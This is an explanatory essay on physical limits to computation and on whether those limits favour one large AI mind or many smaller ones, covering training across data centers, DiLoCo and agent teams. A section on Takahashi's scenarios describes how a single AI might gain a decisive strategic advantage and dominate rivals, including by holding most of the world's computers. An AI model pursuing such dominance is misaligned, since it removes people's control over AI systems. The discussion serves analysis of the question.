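Raw speed helps a single mind only if its parts can combine their results. In a second paper in the same series, Earley finds that communication in a large reversible computer slows down even more than computation.

The reason is easiest to see in a computer made of molecules. When each molecule has very little energy available, it steps backward almost as often as forward and makes progress only through a slight forward bias, b. Two molecules can exchange information only when both are at the meeting point. Each is there for a small fraction of the time, roughly proportional to b, so the chance that both are there at once is proportional to b². An ordinary computer could make the first arrival wait for the second, but waiting is irreversible and uses energy that this machine doesn't have.

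The bias falls as 1/√R, so each processor in a machine 100 times wider works 10 times more slowly, while exchanges between processors happen 100 times more slowly. Earley writes that communication tends to "freeze out" as machines become very large, and argues that the same holds for other kinds of reversible computers, including quantum ones. Letting only a few processors synchronize at a time, and giving those a larger share of the energy, would partly help. That would suit an organization in which most parts work alone and report occasionally, but not a mind that needed constant exchange among all its parts.

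Correcting errors also produces heat that reversible computing can't avoid, because turning several possible wrong states into one right state erases information. Sandberg cites an estimate that molecular memory could hold about 5 × 10^21 bits per cubic centimeter. Suppose cosmic rays and other disturbances flip one bit in a million each second. At room temperature, even perfectly efficient correction would then release about 14 watts per cubic meter, enough to limit an uncooled ball to a radius of about 100 meters. For a planet-sized ball, errors would have to be roughly 100,000 times rarer, which good shielding might achieve. Sandberg notes that dealing with the outside world is harder to make reversible, because a machine can't count on being able to undo what it has learned from a changing environment.

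### Zeus, a planet full of wires

Sandberg sketched a design called Zeus to see what else would limit a planet-sized brain if engineers solved the heat problem. Zeus is a sphere of diamond-like material 9,000 kilometers in radius, with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. It could not be much larger, because pressure at the center would crush solid diamond if the radius exceeded about 9,760 kilometers. Halving the density would double the maximum radius and quadruple the mass, but signals would take longer to cross it.

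Zeus consists of small processing nodes, each 0.3 millimeters wide so that light can cross one in a single step, which lasts a picosecond (a trillionth of a second). Each node has about 100 links to other nodes. Nearly all go to neighbors, and only 1% cross the sphere. This arrangement, called a small-world network, needs few long wires but still lets any node reach any other in a few hops.

Even so, the long wires take up nearly all the space:

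- One long link per node, with each link shared by two nodes, makes half a long link per node.
- An average long link runs about 12,000 kilometers and has a cross-section of 10^-14 square meters, a tenth of a micrometer on each side. Its volume is 1.2 × 10^-7 cubic meters.
- Each node therefore needs about 6 × 10^-8 cubic meters of long-range wiring, while the node itself occupies 2.7 × 10^-11.

The ratio is about 2,200 to 1. The most compact layout puts the nodes in a shell only 1,350 meters thick, wrapped around an interior full of cables, much as the cortex wraps around the brain's white matter. (Sandberg's count of 5 × 10^37 nodes is too high; these volumes leave room for about 5 × 10^28.)

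Wiring outgrows processing because a bigger sphere needs longer wires as well as more of them. If the number of nodes grew with the volume, as r³, and the length of each long link grew with the radius r, the total volume of wire would grow as r⁴. With Zeus's components, wires and nodes would take equal space in a sphere about 4 kilometers in radius. In a much larger sphere, each added node would need so much cable that the number of nodes could grow only about as fast as the surface area. Coolant pipes limit the number of nodes in the same way.

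The estimate depends on how many long links a mind needs. If Zeus had a thousand times fewer long links, or one for every 2,000 nodes, the wiring would take up only about twice as much space as the nodes. Many parts could also share a cable by taking turns. Both changes would save space by reducing how much information distant parts can exchange, which would make the machine more like a network of separate computers. No one knows how sparse the connections in a single mind can be.

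Zeus would also have to produce very little heat. Sandberg keeps it at 4 kelvins, where the whole sphere can radiate only 10^10 watts, about as much as ten large power stations produce. That allows 2.6 × 10^32 bit erasures per second, or around 5,000 per node. A node that takes a trillion steps per second could therefore erase only one bit every 200 million steps. Heat from communication counts toward the same limit. If the energy in each signal turned into heat on arrival, the long links could carry only about 7,000 bits per second each, although Sandberg expects a careful design to recover most of that energy.

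The delays are severe too, because each node takes 40 billion steps in the time light takes to cross an average long link. The nodes would therefore do nearly all their work before a signal arrived from the other side.

### The ultimate limits are much farther away

Quantum mechanics and gravity also set limits, but heat and wiring would stop a designer long before those limits did.

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* gives the best-known calculation. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, so it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. If one kilogram of matter could use all its mass-energy for computation, it would perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, and in a volume of one liter it could store about 10^31 bits. Its memory would be hotter than half a billion kelvins,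 like a piece of the Big Bang. A computer made of ordinary matter, with one bit per atom, might still perform 10^40 operations per second.

Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, shows that energy alone doesn't cap the speed of a computation. A firm limit also needs assumptions about how densely information can be packed and how fast it can travel. This weakens the theoretical ceiling but makes little practical difference, because heat limits real machines to much lower speeds. A liter of processors that gives off 100 watts per cubic centimeter could erase at most 3.5 × 10^25 bits per second at room temperature, even with perfect efficiency, which is 25 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's figure. Lloyd's laptop-sized computer would have to expel 4 × 10^26 watts, about the entire output of the Sun, just to correct its errors.

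For memory, the outermost limit is the Bekenstein bound. A region of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

I = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits

where c is the speed of light. For a sphere with Zeus's mass and radius this comes to about 2 × 10^75 bits. Filled entirely with the molecular memory described above, with no room for processors or wires, the same sphere would hold about 10^49.

Only a black hole reaches the bound. In Lloyd's analysis, it is also the computer whose parts communicate fastest relative to how fast they compute. The one-liter machine would flip each bit about 10 billion times while a signal crossed it. In a black hole, flipping a bit takes about as long as sending a signal across, so every part can influence every other within roughly one step. It is unknown whether anyone could program a black hole or read out the answer, and a one-kilogram black hole would evaporate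 in about 10^-19 seconds.

### Small and fast, or large and slow

Builders with a fixed amount of matter can therefore choose between one large, slow computer and many small, fast ones. The quantum-dot ball 46 kilometers in radius, which runs at a tenth of full speed, contains enough material for a million balls 460 meters in radius. These could all run at full speed if they were far enough apart not to heat one another. Together they would perform ten times as many operations per second, and light would cross each one in a hundredth of the time. But they would use a hundred times as much power and give off a hundred times as much heat, so the large ball would do ten times as much computation per joule.

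So builders with plenty of energy but little matter would do better with small, hot, fast machines, while those with plenty of matter but little energy would do better with a large, cool, slow one. Signal delay still limits size at any temperature, so a mind that has to respond within microseconds can't have a radius of 46 kilometers.

Sandberg imagines a swarm of warm processors around a star. It could erase about 30 trillion times as many bits per second as Zeus because it has much more power and surface area, but messages between its distant processors would take an average of eleven minutes to arrive. Builders could also combine the two designs, with cold spheres like Zeus orbiting outside the swarm and serving as its memory.

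## Do today's AI systems run into these limits?

The machines that train today's AI models only fill buildings, but their engineers already have to work around slow signals and slow memory. Most of the delay comes from switches, software and the time chips need to fetch data, and very little comes from the speed of light. Engineers have found ways around much of the delay.

### Why training needs constant exchange

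A language model is a stack of layers, each of which is mostly large tables of weights. In training, a computer splits a batch of text into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and predicts each token from the ones before it. It then works out how slightly changing each weight would have reduced the errors, adjusts the weights, and moves on to the next batch. A large model has too many weights to fit on one chip. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) estimates that training a model with 1.8 trillion weights takes at least 256 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), each with 80 gigabytes of memory.

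Engineers can split the work by giving each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The groups have to add up their adjustments after every batch, which means each group receives about two numbers for every weight. Engineers can also put different layers on different chips, or divide a single layer among several. Chips that share a layer have to combine their partial results before the next layer can start.

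Some of the work has to happen in order, however. Each layer needs the output of the layer before it, and each batch starts from the weights that the previous batch left behind. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, used this to estimate the largest training run anyone could finish in three months, with any number of chips:

- One multiplication of two tables takes at least 9 microseconds, about half for the chip to do even the smallest one and half for the network to combine the results.
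- A model with 100 layers needs 400 of these in a row for each batch, which takes 3.6 milliseconds.
- Three months leave time for about 2.2 billion batches. With 4 million tokens in each, the model can train on about 8.6 × 10^15 tokens.
- By a common rule of thumb, a model should train on 20 tokens per weight, so this one would have about 430 trillion weights.
- Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or roughly 2 × 10^31 in total.

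Erdil and Schneider-Joseph called this the "latency wall". More chips would not help, because the steps that take up the time have to run one after another.

They expected a milder problem much sooner, at around 10^28 operations, when chips would start to spend a lot of their time waiting for data. An H100 GPU can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory, so it reaches full speed only if it uses each number many times. Spreading a run over more chips gives each chip less work and fewer chances to reuse the data it has fetched. The largest runs in 2024 had used about 10^26 operations. At the growth rate of the time, runs would reach 10^28 in about three years and the wall in about seven.

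### A wall that moves

The wall's position scales with the square of the batch size, so a batch ten times larger allows a run a hundred times larger. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used batches of up to 63 million tokens, about sixteen times the size in the original estimate. If nothing else changed, that would move the wall to about 5 × 10^33 operations.

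Batches can't grow forever, because beyond some critical size a larger batch improves the model very little. Newer research suggests that the critical size grows with the square root of the amount of training text. It would reach 1.1 billion tokens for a dataset of 2,000 trillion tokens, though this extrapolates far beyond any existing run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had considered a similarly optimistic case, in which the latency wall moved to 3 × 10^36 operations. A run of that size would use more energy than the world does in a year. The latency wall therefore mostly limits a particular way of training.

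Today's systems are much closer to the milder limit. According to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the time the original took. At roughly 2 × 10^25 operations each, those runs would total 1.4 × 10^27 operations, a seventh of the level at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected trouble. Lee expected another data center, Colossus 2, to have more than double the Atlanta site's capacity by the end of 2026, and Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be able to do over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. Three months at that rate would total about 1.4 × 10^28 operations, which is above that level.

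Much smaller groups of chips already run into delays. *X-MoE* (2025) measured how long GPUs in the Frontier supercomputer took to exchange data when each had something to send to every other. The time hardly changed between 32 and 256 GPUs, then rose sharply. A Frontier rack holds up to 256 GPUs, so larger groups have to send messages between racks, and the researchers suspect that traffic from other jobs delays those messages. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) reports that synchronized training becomes more sensitive to slow chips as clusters grow, since one slow chip can hold up all the rest.

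### One model in many buildings

Companies have a reason to spread a training run over several sites anyway, because few places can supply enough electricity for it. Epoch AI described a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run shared by 23 data centers, each near an existing gas power plant, with 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber linking them. The run would use 5 × 10^28 operations, a hundred times as many as the training of Grok 4, the largest run at the time.

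Delay would be a minor problem. Each batch would take about 4.8 seconds to process, and a signal would need 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. That makes the delay ratio S about 0.005, the same as for a microprocessor in 1999. Transmitting the data would take longer than the signal's travel time. Even with links 30 times as fast as a large transatlantic cable, each exchange would take about 220 milliseconds, lengthening training by at most 5%. The network would cost around $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. These figures assume that engineers have solved the problems inside each data center, including the ones Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected at this scale.

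Companies have already split training across multiple sites on a less ambitious scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and NVIDIA tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also reports that several leading models were trained on chips in more than one data center.

In all of these plans the sites exchange data after every batch. A method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, lets them do so much less often:

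1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for a set number of batches.
3. It then calculates how far each of its weights has moved from the starting point.
4. The sites average these changes and apply the average to the starting weights, along with some momentum from earlier rounds.
5. Every site replaces its own weights with the result and begins again.

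Sites that exchange data every 500 batches, rather than after every batch, send a five-hundredth as much. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes the resulting loss in performance as small, but the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as dividing the computing power by 1.5. If that trend continued, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing power as a run at a single site.

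A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the weights a part at a time and keeps training while they travel. The sites still have to keep pace with one another, so a single breakdown can stop them all. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind version that removes this requirement. A central program, the synchronizer, does the averaging. It divides the weights into 24 fragments and updates them in turn, one per step. The synchronizer can go ahead as soon as one site has reported, but it waits a little for others if there is time to spare. Sites that have processed more text count for more in the average. If a site breaks down, the others carry on, and when it returns it copies recent weights from a working site.

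Here is how this compares with conventional training for a model with 5 billion weights.

| | Conventional | Decoupled DiLoCo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bandwidth needed between eight data centers | 198 gigabits per second | 0.84 gigabits per second |
| Share of computing time that does useful work | 58% | 88% |
| Average score on text tests | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Average score on image tests | 59.4 | 58.6 |

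The bandwidth figures are simulated, and so are the failures behind the other rows, which assume 1.2 million chips that each break down about once a year. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement, compares the 88% with 27% for conventional training. The 27% is for a system that can't continue without its failed chips, so 58% is the fairer comparison.

The loss in quality is small but may not be zero. In separate tests on models with 2, 5 and 9 billion weights, text scores were about equal to those from conventional training, while image scores were 0.8 to 2.1 points lower at every size. The team argues that the method does better relative to conventional training as models grow, but its largest quality comparison used models with 9 billion weights, and leading models are much larger.

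Google DeepMind trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, using links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran about as fast as in a single data center, and more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same links. The paper calls the second comparison "somewhat contrived", since anyone planning to train conventionally over such distances would install faster links.

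So a single model no longer has to be trained in a single building. At any moment, each site has a slightly different version of the model, with some fragments as much as 24 steps out of date. The sites share their updates with a delay, and none has to wait for the others before its next step.

Volunteers and small companies have trained models over the ordinary internet. To train one of these, INTELLECT-1, contributors' machines worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes synchronizing. By the end of 2025, the largest such runs had used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the leading models.

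*Agora* (2026), another internet-based project, found that latency and the type of GPU, not bandwidth, limited the speed of its live run. It also found that delay is easier to hide in larger models. Doubling the width of a layer doubles the data it passes on but quadruples the computation, so chips have more work to fill the time each message takes to travel, as long as the distances stay the same.

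### Why companies run many copies

Running a finished model is more sensitive to delay than training it. The model has to work through all its layers to write one token before it can start on the next. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures, a 100-layer model needs 200 multiplications in a row for each token, which take 1.8 milliseconds and limit it to about 550 tokens per second, no matter how many chips it has. If each multiplication also had to wait for a signal to travel the length of Epoch AI's 4,800-kilometer network, a single token would take almost five seconds. It therefore makes sense to keep each running model on a few closely linked machines and use any extra machines to run more copies.

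Copies also need less hardware each when they run together, because they can share the work of reading memory. Suppose a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each runs on one H100. The chip can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it can read all the weights about 48 times per second. With one user, it reads them all for each token, so it writes about 48 tokens per second and uses only about a three-hundredth of its capacity for arithmetic. With 100 users, it can read each weight once and apply it to all 100 conversations, which engineers call batching. This gives nearly 4,800 tokens per second for the same amount of reading.

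The real gain is smaller, because each conversation needs some memory of its own to keep track of what has been said. The weights in this example take up 70 of the chip's 80 gigabytes, so all the conversations have to fit into the remaining 10. Once that space is full, the provider has to load the weights onto another chip. (Each conversation counts as a separate copy with its own memory, even when a hundred of them share one set of weights.)

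Demand also favors running many copies of a model. Millions of people want answers at the same time, mostly about unrelated things, so the copies rarely need to exchange anything. And the developer pays for training only once, however many copies it runs.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold every year. At that rate, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. If hardware spending also kept growing as it has, ten billion instances could run a decade from now for every one running today. They point out that more advanced models may each need much more computing power, in which case fewer could run.

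### One agent or a team?

Once many copies of a model are running, several can work together on one task. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine and reacting to the results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and maximum total number of steps, so each member of a team got fewer steps than an agent working alone.

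They tried four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without checking them. In a centralized team, a lead agent hands out work and reviews the results. In a decentralized team, all the agents debate with one another. A hybrid team has a leader and some direct discussion among the agents. The table gives the relative change in success rate compared with a single agent, so +81% means the rate rose from 35% to 63%.

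| Task | Best result for a team | Worst result for a team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | +81% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | +9% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work | +6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line jobs | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralized) |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

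Financial analysis is easy to divide. One agent can look into regulation while others read company filings and news, and the leader combines the findings. A single agent had to do these searches one after another and ran out of steps before it could research in much depth.

The Minecraft tasks are hard to divide. To make a diorite wall, a single agent took three steps. It looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

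Kim and colleagues call this cost a "coordination tax". A single agent can see its whole history, while agents in a team have to condense what they know into short messages. They cite earlier research in which agents' understanding of their surroundings overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions.

They also found that extra agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This effect is hard to separate from that of the task itself, because single agents did better at the Minecraft tasks (57%) than at financial analysis (35%). The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. If the pattern holds, newer models should gain less from working in teams on tasks like these.

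The exact percentages are uncertain, partly because the software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks per combination, so a single task changes a success rate by five percentage points. The researchers' formula predicted the best structure for 87% of the combinations not used to fit it, but it explained only 37% of the variation in performance. The budgets limited the number of steps but not everything the teams used, so they were not fully equal. Measured coordination overhead ranged from 58% for independent teams to 515% for hybrid ones.

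Errors spread most in independent teams, because nobody checks one agent's mistakes before they reach the final answer. One measure uses the length of the agents' records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. By that measure, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. Failure rates differed much less, with teams overall failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Even in the Minecraft tasks, where independent teams did worst, they failed 83% of the time, compared with 43% for single agents.

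A newer study, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), had teams of different sizes build web applications. The number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents, and in larger teams coordination used up the tokens saved. The study measured token use, so it doesn't show whether a single agent with the same token budget would have built a better application.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the future to belong to large societies of agents anyway. In their view, an agent with a hard problem will split into copies, give them subtasks and combine the results. They cite research on reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which seem to give more accurate answers because they simulate debates between several points of view within a single chain of thought. The same research could equally be an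 argument for single agents, because a model that can simulate a debate gets some of the benefits of a team without sending any messages.

### How much of this is physics?

The speed of light contributed almost nothing to the teams' difficulties. At 50 tokens per second, an agent takes four seconds to write a 200-token message, and optical fiber can carry it to the other side of the Earth in about a tenth of a second. The teams could have done about as well with their members on different continents. Conflicting interests can't explain the losses either, because all the members were working toward the same result.

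Distance matters little inside a data center too. Light in a fiber crosses a 100-meter hall in half a microsecond, a small part of the 9-microsecond delay that causes the latency wall. Today's chips use millions of times more energy than the Landauer limit, and a shortage of power plants and grid connections is pushing companies toward several sites.

Distance has little effect on today's AI systems mainly because each batch takes so long to process. If computers became a million times faster and the batches stayed the same size, each batch in Epoch AI's plan would take 4.8 microseconds, and S for the 4,800-kilometer network would rise from 0.005 to 5,000. Returning S to 0.005 would require shrinking the whole network to about five meters across, or 2.4 kilometers if the sites exchanged data only once every 500 batches.

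Training a model across a continent is also easier than running a mind across one. The training sites can work from old weights for a while because their changes can be averaged later, and the finished model then runs in one place. A mind that had to make a decision every few seconds, using knowledge scattered over thousands of kilometers, couldn't wait as long to combine that knowledge.

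## Do the limits favour many minds over one?

The argument that physical limits lead to many competing AIs has four premises:

1. A mind that has to respond within a given time can be only so large.
2. Quick responses are valuable enough that minds will stay within that size.
3. The matter and energy left over will go to other minds.
4. Those other minds will have goals of their own.

Signal delay is enough to establish the first premise. Physics can inform the other three but not settle them.

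### Takahashi's four futures

In a paper first presented in Japan in 2018, Takahashi sets out four ways the development of AI might end:

- Singleton: one AI keeps improving itself until it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Takahashi defines this strictly, as having an effective answer to every move an opponent could make.
- Multipolar: such a lead remains possible, but treaties, politics or competition keep anyone from reaching it.
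- Ecosystem: AIs stop improving before any of them could get that far. Many AIs depend on one another, and people depend on them too heavily to switch them off, as with the power grid today.
- Upper bound: AI never learns to operate without human instructions.

Takahashi lists six constraints that could decide among these futures. Two of them, relative advantage and locality, concern the number of independent powers.

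Relative advantage means staying ahead of rivals that control similar amounts of matter and energy. To do this, an AI has to predict what the others will do, looking further ahead than the time they need to react and the time messages need to travel. The computation this takes can grow very quickly with each move predicted. If looking one move further ahead takes ten times as much computation, an AI with a thousand times its rival's computing power can look only three moves further. Takahashi concludes that a slight lead in intelligence would not be enough for dominance, and that a lead would have to be overwhelming to be secure.

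How much a lead in computing power helps depends on the problem. If the work grows only with the square of the number of variables, a thousand times the computing power lets an AI handle about 32 times as many variables, a much more useful lead. Genewein and colleagues also point out that the theoretical limits on hard problems often describe the worst case, and that approximate methods can do well with far less computation. An AI that already held most of the world's computers might not need to outguess anyone. Takahashi allows for this route to a singleton, and for another in which one AI gets a large lead by luck and makes it permanent before the others catch up.

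Locality is the constraint that comes from the speed of light. An AI responds slowly if its main parts are far apart, but if they are close together, it is slow to affect distant places. It could avoid the second delay by placing copies in those places beforehand. But the copies would sometimes have to agree on what to do, and Takahashi uses two theorems about computer networks to argue that needing to agree limits how fast they can act.

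### When two sites have to agree

Suppose one AI runs a site on Earth and another on the Moon, 1.3 light-seconds away. Both sites sell fuel from the same depot, which holds 100 tonnes, and each keeps its own copy of the sales records. The link between them fails, and each site receives an order for 60 tonnes.

If both sites accept, they have promised 120 tonnes. If they wait for the link to come back, their customers get no answer. The CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved two years later, shows that there is no perfect way out. No network can guarantee all three of the following:

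- Consistency: every site answers as if there were a single, up-to-date record.
- Availability: every working site answers every request.
- Partition tolerance: the system keeps its guarantees even when messages between sites get lost.

Since real links do fail, the designers' choice is usually between consistency and availability while a link is down.

The other theorem, which Michael Fischer, Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985, is about reaching agreement. Suppose the two sites have to choose one customer for the fuel, each proposes its own, and the Earth site receives nothing from the Moon. If the Moon site has crashed, the Earth site should decide alone. But the Moon site's message may just be slow, and the Moon site, perhaps having received nothing either, may be about to choose its own customer. If messages can take any length of time, the Earth site can never wait long enough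 to be sure which has happened. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed that however many sites there are, if even one might crash, no procedure with fixed rules can guarantee that the others will reach agreement in a finite time.

Takahashi writes that a single failure makes agreement in finite time impossible. This is too strong, because the theorem rules out only a guarantee of such agreement. With three or more sites, a procedure that tosses a coin whenever it gets stuck will reach agreement with probability 1 if most of the sites keep working. Engineers also set time limits, which work if messages have a known maximum delay. They can calculate the delay due to the speed of light in advance, so it is easy to handle this way, and the difficulty comes from unpredictable delays and breakdowns.

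Takahashi grants that a system can often avoid both difficulties by waiting for repairs, and concludes only that there is a limit to how quickly a distributed system can guarantee a response. This is right, but the simplest form of the limit can be shown without either theorem. Even when the link works perfectly, a site that checks with the other before accepting an order has to wait 2.6 seconds, which would feel like a month to a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human.

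The sites can avoid much of the checking if each gets 50 tonnes of its own to sell. Both can then accept small orders immediately, whether or not the link works. But while the link is down, each site has to turn away the order for 60 tonnes, even though the depot has enough to fill it.

The theorems don't limit how large a mind can be or how many minds there will be. The two sites would face the same difficulty whether they were halves of one mind, a pair of copies, or two separate businesses with a shared depot. The difficulty doesn't come from a conflict of interest either, since both sites in the example are trying to sell the same fuel for the same owner.

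### A mind around a black hole

In June 2025, about 25 researchers met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss "Dyson Minds", hypothetical AIs that run on the energy of the giant black holes at the centers of galaxies, and how astronomers might detect them. One of their questions was how much the builders of such minds would give up for speed. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports their conclusions.

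Gas falling toward a black hole gives off a lot of light before it disappears. A swarm of machines could collect this light, but machines that are too close would overheat. The light reaching each square meter falls with the square of the distance, so a brighter source requires a wider swarm, which signals take longer to cross. If the source is four times as bright, the machines have to be twice as far away to stay at the same temperature, and signals between them take twice as long.

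Curtis and colleagues give figures for two black holes. Machines around one with a million times the Sun's mass, shining about as brightly as it can, would have to be roughly a parsec (3.26 light-years) away to run at room temperature. The black hole at the center of the Milky Way emits less than a millionth of the power possible for its mass, so machines there could be as close as 100 times the Earth-Sun distance. Signals from the center would reach them in about 14 hours.

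In the workshop's main example, a swarm with a radius of one parsec surrounds a black hole of ten million solar masses. A signal takes 3.3 years to get from the center to the shell, so a machine on the shell waits more than six years for a reply from the center and 13 years for one from the opposite side. Large amounts of data take even longer. A spacecraft full of storage devices might take about one orbit, or 30,000 years, to deliver them. A single radio link of the kind the researchers considered would take at least as long to send around 10^21 bytes.

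They concluded that such a system should need very little synchronization, under the motto "map locally, reduce rarely". Each machine does as much work as it can with what is nearby, and the system combines results only when it has to. The DiLoCo training method works in a similar way. Evolutionary algorithms would suit this design. Each region would try many variations on a solution, keep the best, and trade some with other regions when their orbits brought them close. If one machine broke, the rest would carry on. Another option is a collection of specialized modules that work alone for long periods, although Curtis and colleagues consider this a poor choice for anyone who wants a single coherent mind.

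The participants distinguished coherent from incoherent Dyson Minds. The parts of a coherent one would remain a single entity. This would take extraordinary continuity of purpose, because builders would have to add to the swarm over tens of thousands of years. An incoherent one would be more like an ecosystem, in which clusters of computers, cultures and agents of many sizes sometimes cooperate and sometimes compete.

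Curtis and colleagues report the view that a coherent mind may have no maximum size, as long as its architecture can adapt to ever longer delays. This is compatible with the limit that the speed of light sets on communication. A mind could be two parsecs wide if it made only one joint decision every 13 years, but it couldn't respond as a whole within a week. The claim is speculative, since adapting to longer delays is most of the difficulty and nobody has designed an architecture that can do it.

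"Coherent" can also mean either that the parts coordinate closely or that they share a purpose. A swarm of a million separate minds that all wanted the same outcome would share a purpose without coordinating closely, and it wouldn't clearly fit either of the workshop's two categories.

### What large and small minds are good for

If a large mind is slow, it needs some other advantage to be worth building, such as pooled knowledge. Two facts that together solve a problem don't help if they are in separate minds that never think to share them. A single mind can also do better on problems that don't divide well, like the Minecraft tasks on which teams of AI agents did much worse than single agents.

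A large mind also has to learn each thing only once, whereas people have to teach every new generation. It has less of an advantage over a population of AIs, because developers can copy what one AI has learned to the others or average the results of separate training, as DiLoCo does. But Genewein and colleagues point out that learning from a record of someone else's actions doesn't always teach an agent how to act.

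Sharing also takes bandwidth. Hippke (2019), in *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions*, allows up to 10^15 bytes for the contents of a human brain. Sending that much takes about 90 days at a gigabit per second and 250 years at a megabit per second. An AI could share everything it knew quickly within a data center, where links are much faster, but it might have to select what to send to another star.

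Hippke also speculates that digital minds with good enough links would tend to become one. As they exchanged thoughts, their beliefs and cultures would mix, until an outside observer saw a "group mind" that pursued aligned objectives without destructive competition or war. He makes this point only in a footnote to a paper about interstellar communication, and people who talk constantly can still disagree. But it suggests that the number of minds may depend on how well they are linked, and that there may be no sharp point at which two minds become one.

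Small minds are faster than large ones, and there are other reasons to prefer a group of them. One is resilience, since an accident that destroys one mind leaves the others intact. Copies of a single AI are less resilient than this suggests, though, because they all share any flaw in the original.

Specialization is another possible reason for favouring many minds, but it has contributed little so far. According to Genewein and colleagues, specialization in today's groups of AI agents is often superficial, because the members are general-purpose models with different instructions, and the gains come mostly from working in parallel. They consider it an open question whether near-identical AIs can achieve the synergy that human groups get from members with different skills.

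Evans and colleagues use history to make a broader case for many minds. They argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of social organization rather than from better individual brains. Language let each generation build on the last, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions handle problems that no member understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep the grain accounts without knowing what they did for the economy. Evans and colleagues expect AI to grow like a city, through new forms of social organization.

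Human history is a good reason to take groups seriously, but people had to organize to do more than one person could. They couldn't make their brains a thousand times larger or copy a skill directly from one head to another. AI developers can enlarge a model, copy it, or do both, and human history provides little evidence about which works better.

Genewein and colleagues, who work mainly at Google DeepMind, leave open whether running more AIs or building larger ones yields more intelligence for the same amount of computing, and they call for research to find out. They argue that if individual AIs stopped improving at about human level, developers could still run millions of them, and the resulting organizations might be superhuman even if no member were a genius. Under their definition, a superintelligent system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one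 problem for ten years, and it can consist of millions of instances.

Their list of fundamental limits includes the speed of light and the Landauer limit, but they don't use these when they compare groups with larger models. They expect the cost of computing power and the growing effort of organizing members to hold groups back. But one of their physical limits does favor groups. Many experiments, such as those on living organisms, take a fixed amount of time however clever the experimenter is, so a hundred minds that each run one can learn more in a year than a single mind that runs them in turn.

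The best size for a mind therefore depends on the task. Here is how the considerations apply to five examples.

| Task | What matters most | What it favors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dodging debris with a millisecond's warning | Quick response | A small mind on the spot, at most 150 km wide if its parts must exchange a question and an answer |
| A long calculation in which each step needs the one before | Speed of each step | One compact, fast mind |
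| Testing a million designs | Number of tests at once | Many minds that pool their results now and then |
| Finding a pattern in records too large for any small mind | Having everything in one memory | One large mind, even a slow one |
| Planning a star's energy use for the next century | Information from everywhere | One large mind, or many that report to a planner |

A problem that can't be split into parts suits a single mind, but that mind doesn't have to be large. Extra size helps only if the problem needs more memory or processing than a compact mind can provide. Otherwise it just slows each step. So the premise that minds will stay small holds for urgent work and for long chains of reasoning that fit in a small space, but not for slow problems that need a great deal of information in one place. Builders with both kinds of work would want minds of several sizes.

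### Would the remaining matter go to other minds?

After making one mind as large as was useful, a builder could turn the remaining matter into storage, power collectors and simple machines. Curtis and colleagues describe a Dyson Mind with fast controllers near the collectors and radiators, a few coordinators for each ring of the swarm, and one synchronizer for the whole. The controllers might be little smarter than thermostats.

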